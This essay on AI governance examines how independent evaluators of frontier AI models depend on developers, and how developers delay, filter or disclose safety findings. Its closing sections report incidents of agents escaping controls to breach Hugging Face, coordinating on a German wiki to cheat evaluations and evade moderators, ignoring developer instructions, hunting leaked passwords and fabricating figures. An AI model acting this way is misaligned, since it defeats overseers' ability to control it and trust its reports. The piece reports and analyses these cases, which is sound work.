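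Evidence about use is much harder to obtain. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only developers have access to user logs and reports of safety incidents. An outsider can show in a test conversation that a chatbot will sometimes encourage a delusion, but needs the logs to find out how many people have had such a conversation and whether they came back the next day. Anthropic's tool Clio analyses conversations while protecting privacy, but Strauss and colleagues found that it covered only people who used the company's own app, not those who reached the model through other businesses.

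Outsiders have learned a good deal about how social media users behave but little about how the platforms work. With AI the gap is almost the opposite, since outsiders can examine a released model fairly freely but know little about how it affects the people who use it. HCI's experience is therefore a poor guide to research on a released model's behaviour, but a better one to research on its effects, where academics again depend on a company's records.

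European law may reduce this dependence. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026. Researchers should therefore gain a right to request some data under Article 40. But the law has no category for large AI services. ChatGPT qualified because it includes search functions, so OpenAI and researchers may disagree about whether a long personal conversation counts as search.

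### Terms, confidentiality and time

Even when a model is open to the public, the developer's terms of service can forbid people to bypass its safeguards, which researchers have to attempt if they want to know whether the safeguards work. The company could respond by closing a researcher's account or suing. Under one kind of "safe harbour" proposal, developers would promise not to do either when people test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. This would reduce the risk of doing research that is already possible, but it would not give researchers any new data.

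Strauss and colleagues think liability safe harbours are probably necessary before companies will open their usage records to researchers, because a developer that shares these records may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. However, a broad safe harbour could leave injured users with no remedy.

Evaluators who work with a developer before release usually have to agree to keep some information confidential. Non-disclosure agreements can protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but they may also restrict what an evaluator can publish. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. If the developer records the questions and they end up in training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements rarely protect evaluators against this.

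Time may be the simplest restriction. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems in one to three weeks, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat those that go wrong. SecureBio had somewhat longer with GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, receiving access 16 weekdays before the launch.

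### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out commitments for developers that sign it. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, longer than any of the periods above. Where appropriate, developers should also give evaluators the model's hidden instructions, its training data and earlier test results. After release, developers must give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety measures and the models' written reasoning.

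The Code is less precise about how deeply an evaluator may look into a model. It requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but this is their own interpretation. They think developers can clearly provide grey-box access.

Best practice also depends partly on what developers already accept. If every company gives evaluators little access, a regulator will find it harder to argue that good practice requires more. Developers could therefore influence the standard regulators hold them to without lobbying to change the Code.

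### The case for keeping limits

Developers have good reasons not to give every researcher full access to their models. A competitor or hostile government that stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards and without paying for its training. Even the probabilities a model assigns to individual words can reveal details of its design. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and hackers could steal an evaluator's list of the model's weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside tests can complement a developer's internal work but not replace it, and that confidential methods may make exact replication impossible.

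Records of real use raise a stronger privacy concern, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and crimes. Removing names may not protect people if the details they share identify them. The Cambridge Analytica scandal also showed that data collected for academic purposes does not always stay with academics.

Many of these risks call for controlled access rather than refusal. A developer can keep model weights in-house by letting evaluators run approved analyses on its servers, and can set their accounts to expire. Social Science One's advisers proposed secure facilities for sensitive platform data, modelled on those for medical records. Such arrangements take staff time, and some technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large models. But protecting the privacy of individual conversations does not justify withholding a count of how many involved a suicidal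 user.

Security is a good reason to guard a model's weights, but a weak reason to give a trusted evaluator one week instead of four with a model it is already testing. The more likely reasons for the shorter period are the cost of supervising evaluators, late changes to the model and the launch date. A developer worried only about delaying its launch could let the same evaluators continue afterwards. If it instead ended their access on launch day, security would be a poor explanation, because sharing the version without safeguards is no more dangerous a week after the launch than a week before it.

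## How dependence on the developer can affect an evaluator's findings

An evaluator that has tested one unreleased model usually hopes to test the next. The developer may also pay the evaluator, supply its computing power and later hire its staff. Each tie could affect a finding even if everyone is honest, because evaluators constantly make judgements that reasonable people would make differently. They decide whether an odd result deserves another week of work, and whether to call weak evidence of danger "concerning" or "inconclusive".

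### Four kinds of dependence

An evaluator that charges a fee works on the question its client agreed to pay for. If the fee is fixed, each extra day spent on a strange result reduces the evaluator's profit, and a team near its deadline may sincerely decide that the result was probably noise. Fees for other services can matter even more. According to Tech Policy Press, Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

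Free computing creates a less obvious tie to the developer. Developers charge for tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and long tests of AI agents use many of them. Free tokens allow a small organisation to run tests it could not otherwise afford. But if a developer gives plenty of tokens for short question-and-answer tests and few for long tasks, the evaluator will search less thoroughly for dangers that appear only in long tasks. Its report could then be too reassuring, even if it described every test accurately.

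The prospect of another invitation can affect even an evaluator that accepts no money. Suppose that after each test a developer invites the evaluator back with probability *p*, and that the relationship ends the first time it does not. The evaluator can then expect *p*/(1 − *p*) further invitations, which is nine if *p* is 90% and four if *p* is 80%. A blunt report that lowered *p* from 90% to 80% would therefore cut the evaluator's expected future work by more than half. Even if the developer makes no threat, an evaluator that suspects such a penalty may choose milder words, or raise a concern in private and leave it out of the report.

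Staff may also hope to work for the developer one day, which could lead them to avoid a reputation for being difficult or gradually adopt the outlook of potential colleagues. Barnes has written that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI developers. Tech Policy Press points out that recruits who come from developers may still own shares they cannot yet sell. But ambition can also make an evaluator tougher, since developers have good reason to hire safety testers who find serious flaws.

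### What evaluators accept from developers

Four organisations that test frontier models have made quite different choices about money. (Transluce, the least familiar of them, is a non-profit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave.)

| Evaluator | Who pays for its evaluations | What developers provide |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | Access and free tokens |
| Apollo Research | Usually the client | Fees and access |
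| Transluce, in its OpenAI pilot | Transluce, apart from computing | Access, computing, devices and workspace |
| UK AISI | The British government | Access and details of safeguards |

METR has the strictest rules on money. When Barnes described its policy, METR capped donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It now refuses them, along with any donations made at those employees' direction. Its donors include foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It still uses "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations and for general research and engineering. If the developers stopped providing them, METR would have to raise more money or do less research. Several companies supply tokens, which makes METR less dependent on any one of them.

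Invitations from developers are harder to replace. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships and covered models made by OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen and had no company involvement. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped inviting METR, it could still test their released models, but it would lose most of the work that made it well known.

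METR has nevertheless published at least one finding that a developer would not have wanted. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some non-public material, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR was not necessarily saying that the risk was high. The review came out in May and evidently did not end the relationship, since METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic that September. This is a single case, though, and Anthropic may gain credibility from working with an evaluator that sometimes disagrees with it.

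METR's relationship with developers was less formal at first. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's work on GPT-4 and the first Claude model took place under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the models' release. It asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, has moved towards commercial income. In its *18 Month Update* (2024), it reported that it was still looking for philanthropists to make regular seven-figure commitments, and that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo said it generally asked clients to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, and accepts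 no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer cannot take part in evaluating it.

In January 2026 Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and took money from investors. It reasoned that a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). Philanthropy still pays for part of its research and its work on governance. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, and it plans to add a second such seat when the board grows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has publicly criticised OpenAI, holds the first seat.

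Apollo Research's conflict policy has a rule about grants and investments, but the rule does not address software sales. Apollo is also building tools that monitor AI agents, and is giving priority to customers at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so some of the companies it evaluates could become buyers of its software. This is a milder version of Arthur Andersen's position at Enron. The rule also does not clearly cover pooled money. The month after it published the policy, Apollo won a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI and Anthropic had contributed.

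Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is a more fully commercial evaluator. Its current assessment at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence. But an evaluator that a developer might buy has far more at stake than a fee, and conflict-of-interest policies written for fees and grants could easily fail to cover a possible sale.

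In early December 2026, Transluce began a six-week assessment inside OpenAI, for which it is taking no payment. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls the report, within limits on confidential information. The two organizations also plan a larger assessment with broader access in early 2027. Transluce will therefore be writing its report while the details of the next project are unsettled, which gives it a strong reason to be tactful.

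UK AISI is publicly funded, so it does not depend on fees. It argues that third-party evaluations gain legitimacy when evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. It doubts that the science is mature enough for anyone to certify a system as safe. Despite its public funding, it too relies on developers for the confidential details it needs to test their safeguards. UK AISI says this work is meant to inform governments and help developers strengthen their security. These aims usually agree, but they could conflict if a government needed to hear that a company had been careless and the institute needed that company's cooperation for its next test.

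UK AISI is also a research partner of some developers. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a joint programme that includes simulating real-world tasks to study AI's effects on the economy. OpenAI helped to fund the institute's alignment grants. There is no sign that these projects have changed a finding, but government funding alone does not make an evaluator independent of the industry.

### FrontierMath and late disclosure

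The best-known dispute about an evaluator's ties to a developer concerns a test of capability, not safety. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original, very difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying for them.

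In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the group's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing their partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to many of the FrontierMath problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) added that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 of them to check for overfitting.

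When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had changed the model since December, and Epoch AI used a different set of problems and probably less computing power. But people who had learned of the funding only after the announcement found it harder to accept an innocent explanation.

Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to contribute and let readers treat the December score with more caution, but OpenAI would still have had access to the solutions. Only the withheld problems could help with that, because scores on them can be compared with scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

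A developer wants a high score in mathematics but often a low one on a safety test, such as a test of whether a model can help build a weapon. The suspicion in a safety test is therefore often that the score is misleadingly low. If the developer knew the questions in advance, it could train the model to refuse those requests, and the model might still help someone who asked in another way. Evaluators need to disclose who paid for the test and who saw the questions in both cases.

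### The Pymetrics audit

Even when an evaluator fully discloses its dependence on a developer, that dependence may still have affected the findings. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examines an audit of Pymetrics' hiring software published in 2021 by FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The audit disclosed that Pymetrics had funded it and agreed its scope. Four of the eight authors worked for the company, and its chief executive was listed last, a position that often indicates a senior role.

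The audit team called its method a "cooperative audit". Pymetrics gave the researchers source code and design details it would normally keep secret, and they examined questions both sides had agreed on. One was whether the software met the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law, and they found that it did. Under this rule, a selection process raises concern if any race, sex or ethnic group passes at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If half of the male applicants pass, for example, at least 40% of the female applicants should too.

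The audit's result could be correct and still leave out much of what an applicant would want to know. Software that picked people at random would tend to satisfy the four-fifths rule, so passing does not show that software identifies good workers. Young and colleagues object that the audit adopted the company's narrow definition of fairness and barely considered the unequal power of employers and applicants. An agreed scope can therefore make an evaluation less critical before anyone has collected data.

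Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited". A customer who saw that phrase would probably not learn about the funding, the agreed scope or the four employees, although all of this was in the paper. The same could happen with AI models. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations by Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI have ended up helping AI companies. Even accurate findings could help them, because a developer can say that outsiders tested its model without explaining what they were allowed to examine.

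Young and colleagues think the Pymetrics audit would probably not have been submitted if it had contradicted the company's claims. They concede that researchers with different arrangements might have reached the same positive result. Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt the audit's scope and presentation than its measurements. Beyond this single example, they cite reviews of many drug trials, which found that company funding was associated with favourable conclusions even when the methods were rigorous.

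FAccT, the conference that accepted the audit, had difficulty managing the conflict of interest. Its reviewers did not see authors' names, a practice meant to prevent favouritism, so they may not have known that Pymetrics employees were among the authors. FAccT also did not require full funding disclosures at the review stage that year. The audit's lead author, Christo Wilson, sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper, and the conference's sponsors included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI.

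FAccT has since required more detailed disclosures. Young and colleagues want a field-wide registry of research funding to make ties easier to find, partly because students and junior researchers may not know who supports their laboratory. They also want many more participants from advocacy and activist groups. Including people affected by a technology would do more than a registry to change what gets evaluated, since an applicant the software had rejected might well have asked a different question from the one the company chose.

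### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

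- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the pollution again, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (tiny particles in smoke), but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most.

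Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, which gave them different incentives. This differs from industrial selection, which works without anyone changing their behaviour.

The trial is strong evidence that dependence can corrupt an audit, but it cannot show which of the changes mattered most. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, for example, because an auditor could still have saved money by inventing the readings. The trial also concerned widespread false reporting, so it is weaker evidence about how an honest evaluator words an uncertain conclusion.

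### How much of the Gujarat reform would work for AI?

The annual audit that Illinois will require is the part of AI evaluation most similar to Gujarat's old system, because developers will hire the auditors themselves. A state could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors, and the trial's results are a good reason to try this. Repeat checks should also work for automated tests. A second team could rerun a sample of them on the same version of a model if the developer had kept that version available.

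Other parts of the Gujarat scheme would be harder to copy. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and two competent engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar results. Many AI thresholds depend on expert judgement, and experts can differ, as Anthropic's red-teamers did about how much a model added to a chemist's knowledge. If a second panel reached a different conclusion from the first, the cause might be ordinary disagreement rather than a softened finding. It would also be difficult to calculate a payment for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

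Random assignment also requires auditors who can do the same work. SecureBio specialises in biology and Goodfire in models' internal workings, so choosing between them at random would make little sense. A regulator could still choose at random among the qualified evaluators in each speciality, but with only two or three candidates, each would often be assigned to the same developer again.

The plants in Gujarat probably cut their pollution because a regulator could act on the reports. An accurate AI evaluation will have less effect if the developer is free to release the model anyway.

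### Pooled funds, audit levels and government evaluators

The common fund that Tech Policy Press proposes would resemble Gujarat's central pool. Large developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different developer after a set period and could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

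This would stop an evaluator's fee from depending on the developer's satisfaction. But the fund would choose its assessors rather than assign them at random, as the Gujarat researchers did, so evaluators could start trying to please the fund. That would be a serious problem if developers controlled it. The proposal cites the Meridian Institute's original management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but the industry's own Frontier Model Forum has since taken over that fund. A pool would also help METR, which already accepts no fees, only if developers had to admit whichever evaluator the fund selected.

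Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would risk something by being too lenient as well as by being too strict.

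The same proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses particular systems. The best current practice is at this level. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically feasible.

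The levels would help readers distinguish a brief test of one model from a thorough investigation, which the phrase "independently audited" does not do. But they mostly describe how much an auditor can verify. An auditor could have all the information AAL-2 requires and still hesitate to offend a client, so a high level would be reassuring only together with the separate rules on independence.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, and by early December 2026 the draft had one Republican backer.

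Evaluators with a legal right to be on a developer's premises would not need its fees or invitations. They might still want to work for it later, especially if it paid much more than the government. Evaluators and developer staff who share an office for years may also come to see problems in the same way, which is one route to the regulatory capture that Gilbert describes. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining the developer, and rotating them, would reduce both risks. Government evaluators would also depend on elected politicians, who may want a national AI company to succeed or a disfavoured one to fail.

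### The cost of keeping a distance

Strict independence can leave an evaluator knowing too little. Barnes argues that developers' safety cases increasingly depend on fine details of how they trained a model, so METR needs staff who follow the latest research closely. Many people with that knowledge work or have worked for developers. A waiting period of several years would exclude some of the best candidates, and a ban on anyone with past ties might leave almost nobody to hire.

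Evaluators who keep their distance from the developer can also test a model too late to catch a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An outsider who sees only the model also cannot check company procedures that affect its safety, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it supplies embedded evaluators, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

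Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project that puts six people inside OpenAI for four months. It says the project builds on earlier work in which the two organisations tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming. That experience should help the team ask better questions. It also means that some evaluators may be assessing methods they helped to study, and people tend to judge their own past work kindly.

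The objection is a good reason to give evaluators more information, but a poor reason to let the developer pay or choose them. An evaluator can work at a developer's office and read its internal records while a public fund pays the salary and another body decides who goes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries, where auditors routinely see confidential records. Rotation is the one safeguard that clearly reduces expertise, because a newcomer may need months to understand a company's systems. Staggered terms would reduce the loss. If half the team left each year, the rest could explain the systems to the newcomers, who would have less reason to defend the previous year's conclusions.

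## How results are filtered before publication

Even an evaluator with no ties to a developer helps the public only if someone publishes the findings. A company that does its own research usually decides alone which findings to publish, and readers of the paper or system card cannot see what it left out.

### Two routes to publication

Researchers at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need their employer's permission to publish a study. Academics who work with AI companies typically accept a similar condition, according to Strauss and colleagues. An approved paper then goes to a journal or conference, where outside referees check the methods and may ask for more analysis. Authors also declare their competing interests, although many social media researchers leave out ties that the rules require them to disclose.

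Studies of people must usually also pass an institutional review board, which weighs the risks to participants against the benefits. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* found that journals routinely waive this requirement for company research, including experiments that tried to alter people's emotions or voting. Independent scientists could not ethically repeat these experiments to check the results.

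In 2020, Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru objected and soon left the company (she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned). FAccT, the conference that published the Pymetrics audit, later accepted the paper, so outside referees approved work that Google's reviewers had rejected.

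AI companies usually publish their safety evaluations without outside referees. Staff run the test, colleagues and managers review the write-up, and the company puts it in a system card or a blog post. The advantage is speed, since a journal might take a year to review a result about a model that the developer will replace in two months. But it also means that usually no one outside the company can insist on a missing comparison or a more cautious conclusion, as a referee could.

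Anthropic has sometimes added an outside reviewer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of an April 2026 risk report, but planned to show that text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the removals were appropriate. Ordinary readers cannot judge this because they cannot see the removed text.

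Such reviews can lose value when they are published late. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October, so for about two months readers had little besides the company's own account of that section. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can influence when outside assessments happen, what they cover and whether they are published, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

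### Research that Meta kept to itself

The best evidence that technology companies withhold unwelcome findings comes from leaks about social media and virtual reality, not from HCI conferences. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. As early as 2017, staff worried that children were lying about their ages to use virtual reality products meant for older people. The four say that Meta deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used the devices. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

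Privacy would be a good reason to delete a recording of a child, but it would hardly justify removing a general conclusion that names nobody. The alleged legal advice is harder to assess, since a lawyer might give it to keep the company out of trouble with regulators or to comply with laws on what companies may record about children. Either way, nobody would have done the research, so there would be no result to suppress or leak.

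In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked research including findings on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. Facebook replied that journalists had misrepresented the work. It said that on 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, more of the teenage girls who struggled with the problem thought Instagram made it better than worse. Body image was the exception. If the research was as balanced as Facebook said, publishing it earlier would have done the company little harm and let outsiders check the findings.

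*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* argues that these leaks probably indicate a much larger volume of suppressed work. That is plausible, since most employees never leak anything. But people who leak documents choose the most alarming ones, so the leaks are poor evidence of how often Meta's research found harm or what share of that research the company withheld.

### Different standards for benefits and harms

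Companies can also influence the published record by how they analyse results. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers commonly call a result significant if this probability is below 0.05. Meta used a looser limit of 0.1 when looking for benefits in an internal study of well-being, and 0.05 in its studies of voter turnout.

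Meta's 2020 election study with academics used a stricter method. When people stopped using Facebook, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. But the team had tested many outcomes, which makes a false alarm more likely. (With 20 outcomes and a threshold of 0.05, one false alarm is expected on average even if nothing has any effect.) After the team corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the result as not significant. The uncorrected result would have counted as an effect on voting by the standard of the turnout studies, and even the corrected p-value was below the 0.1 threshold used in Meta's well-being study.

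The correction was good practice, and the academics had the final say on methods, so this comparison does not show that Meta chose a strict rule to hide a harm. The studies also came from different teams and years. Still, a reader of all of them may conclude that the benefits are established and the harms are not, even though part of the difference comes from the rules.

The choice of what to measure can matter just as much. Twitter studied notes that users attach to misleading posts and found that sharing fell substantially after a note appeared. But most sharing happens early, often before a post has a note, so the effect on total sharing would have been much smaller. The published result was accurate, though most readers probably cared more about the total.

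### Remedies that failed

Facebook employees published a paper reporting a substantial fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts at once. The company was responding to a rise in hate speech during the 2020 protests. Hate speech then declined on all platforms, so some of the fall might have happened without the bans.

Hate speech has been a problem for Facebook since it began, and the company has presumably tried many remedies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, published in October 2025, reported no known paper by the company on a remedy that had failed or made things worse. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the bans were the company's first attempt or only the first to produce a result worth publishing.

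The election study's published results include several that found no effect, such as those on the chronological feed. These are not quite counterexamples, because a finding that a platform's algorithm has no detectable effect on polarisation is good news for the platform, unlike a finding that a remedy fails to reduce hate speech. A null result in most safety evaluations is likewise good news for the developer, who usually hopes to find nothing wrong.

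### How five honest tests can give a misleading number

Selective reporting can mislead even if every result is accurate. In this example with invented numbers, a developer wants to know how often a model's safeguards fail and can choose from five equally valid test set-ups, with different wordings, graders or time limits. The true failure rate is 10%. Each set-up gives an estimate that is right on average but has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The errors are independent and normally distributed.

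If the developer reports only the lowest of the five estimates, the reported rate will average about 6.5%, because the lowest of five values from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, and 10 − (1.163 × 3) ≈ 6.5. Suppose also that company policy allows release if the reported failure rate is below 8%.

| Set-ups tried | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that the lowest is below 8% |
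|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.0% | 25% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 44% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 77% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 95% |

A model that would usually fail this policy with one set-up would therefore usually pass with five. The effect is weaker if the set-ups share some errors, as they probably would when testing the same model. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of five averages about 7.5%.

Results can be filtered this way without anyone intending it. A team that gets a failure rate of 14% may look for a fault in the test, find one and discard the result, but not check a result of 6% as carefully. The developer could avoid the problem by choosing one set-up in advance or by publishing the results from all five. The mean of the five results would be unbiased, with a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points.

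### What developers delayed or withheld in 2025

In 2025, some developers released models before publishing any safety results for them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing it as experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

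In these cases, the timing of disclosure depended heavily on the developers' own definitions. A company that can call a model experimental, or not frontier, can also decide when customers learn about the risks of a model they are already using. None of these cases shows that a developer was hiding a bad result.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One person said the company had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. Someone close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. Strauss and colleagues also say AI companies are keeping more findings internal and drawing their research teams closer to their product teams.

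A six-month delay may serve only to stop competitors from copying a new technique, not to hide harm. If the story about the ChatGPT paper is true, commercial caution can even lead a company to withhold bad news about a rival.

The dispute over OpenAI's economic research concerns which conclusions the company was willing to publish. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to release work that emphasised economic harms from AI, such as lost jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work that covered disruption as well as benefits. Neither a list of the team's projects nor any draft the company rejected is public, so it is hard to tell who is right.

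### Bad news that developers published in 2026

Developers also published many unflattering findings. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model had been getting around its instructions and restrictions to finish tasks. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz doubted that the company had solved the underlying problem but praised it for pausing internal use of the model and describing in detail what had happened.

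That month OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had escaped their controls during a cybersecurity test and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and two outside research groups published technical reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In its own report, OpenAI described repairs to its security and monitoring and argued that its product safeguards would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That argument was reassuring for customers, although the report as a whole was embarrassing for OpenAI.

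OpenAI set the terms of the outside review. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research had a few days at its offices and could examine only about a week of events. That limit excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. The reviewers could therefore publish an honest report that left out part of what outsiders wanted to know.

#### The German wiki

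OpenAI was much less open about another incident. Its agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German programming site that anyone can edit, to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. They made more than 15,000 edits. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the site.

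OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not fully answer the allegation about executives. The company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

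A second incident shows that the first was not a freak event, and people outside OpenAI needed to know that, although there is some sense in not publishing every repetition of a known problem. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

#### OpenAI's new reporting framework

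On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend, and a procedure for reporting future cases. The procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, covers training, testing and public use. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer and have no such target. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders.

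Some of the six cases OpenAI disclosed were quite embarrassing. The company found 27 notes in which an unreleased model told itself to ignore its developer's messages. Another model searched the internet for leaked passwords and, when it couldn't get the earnings figures it wanted, made them up. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

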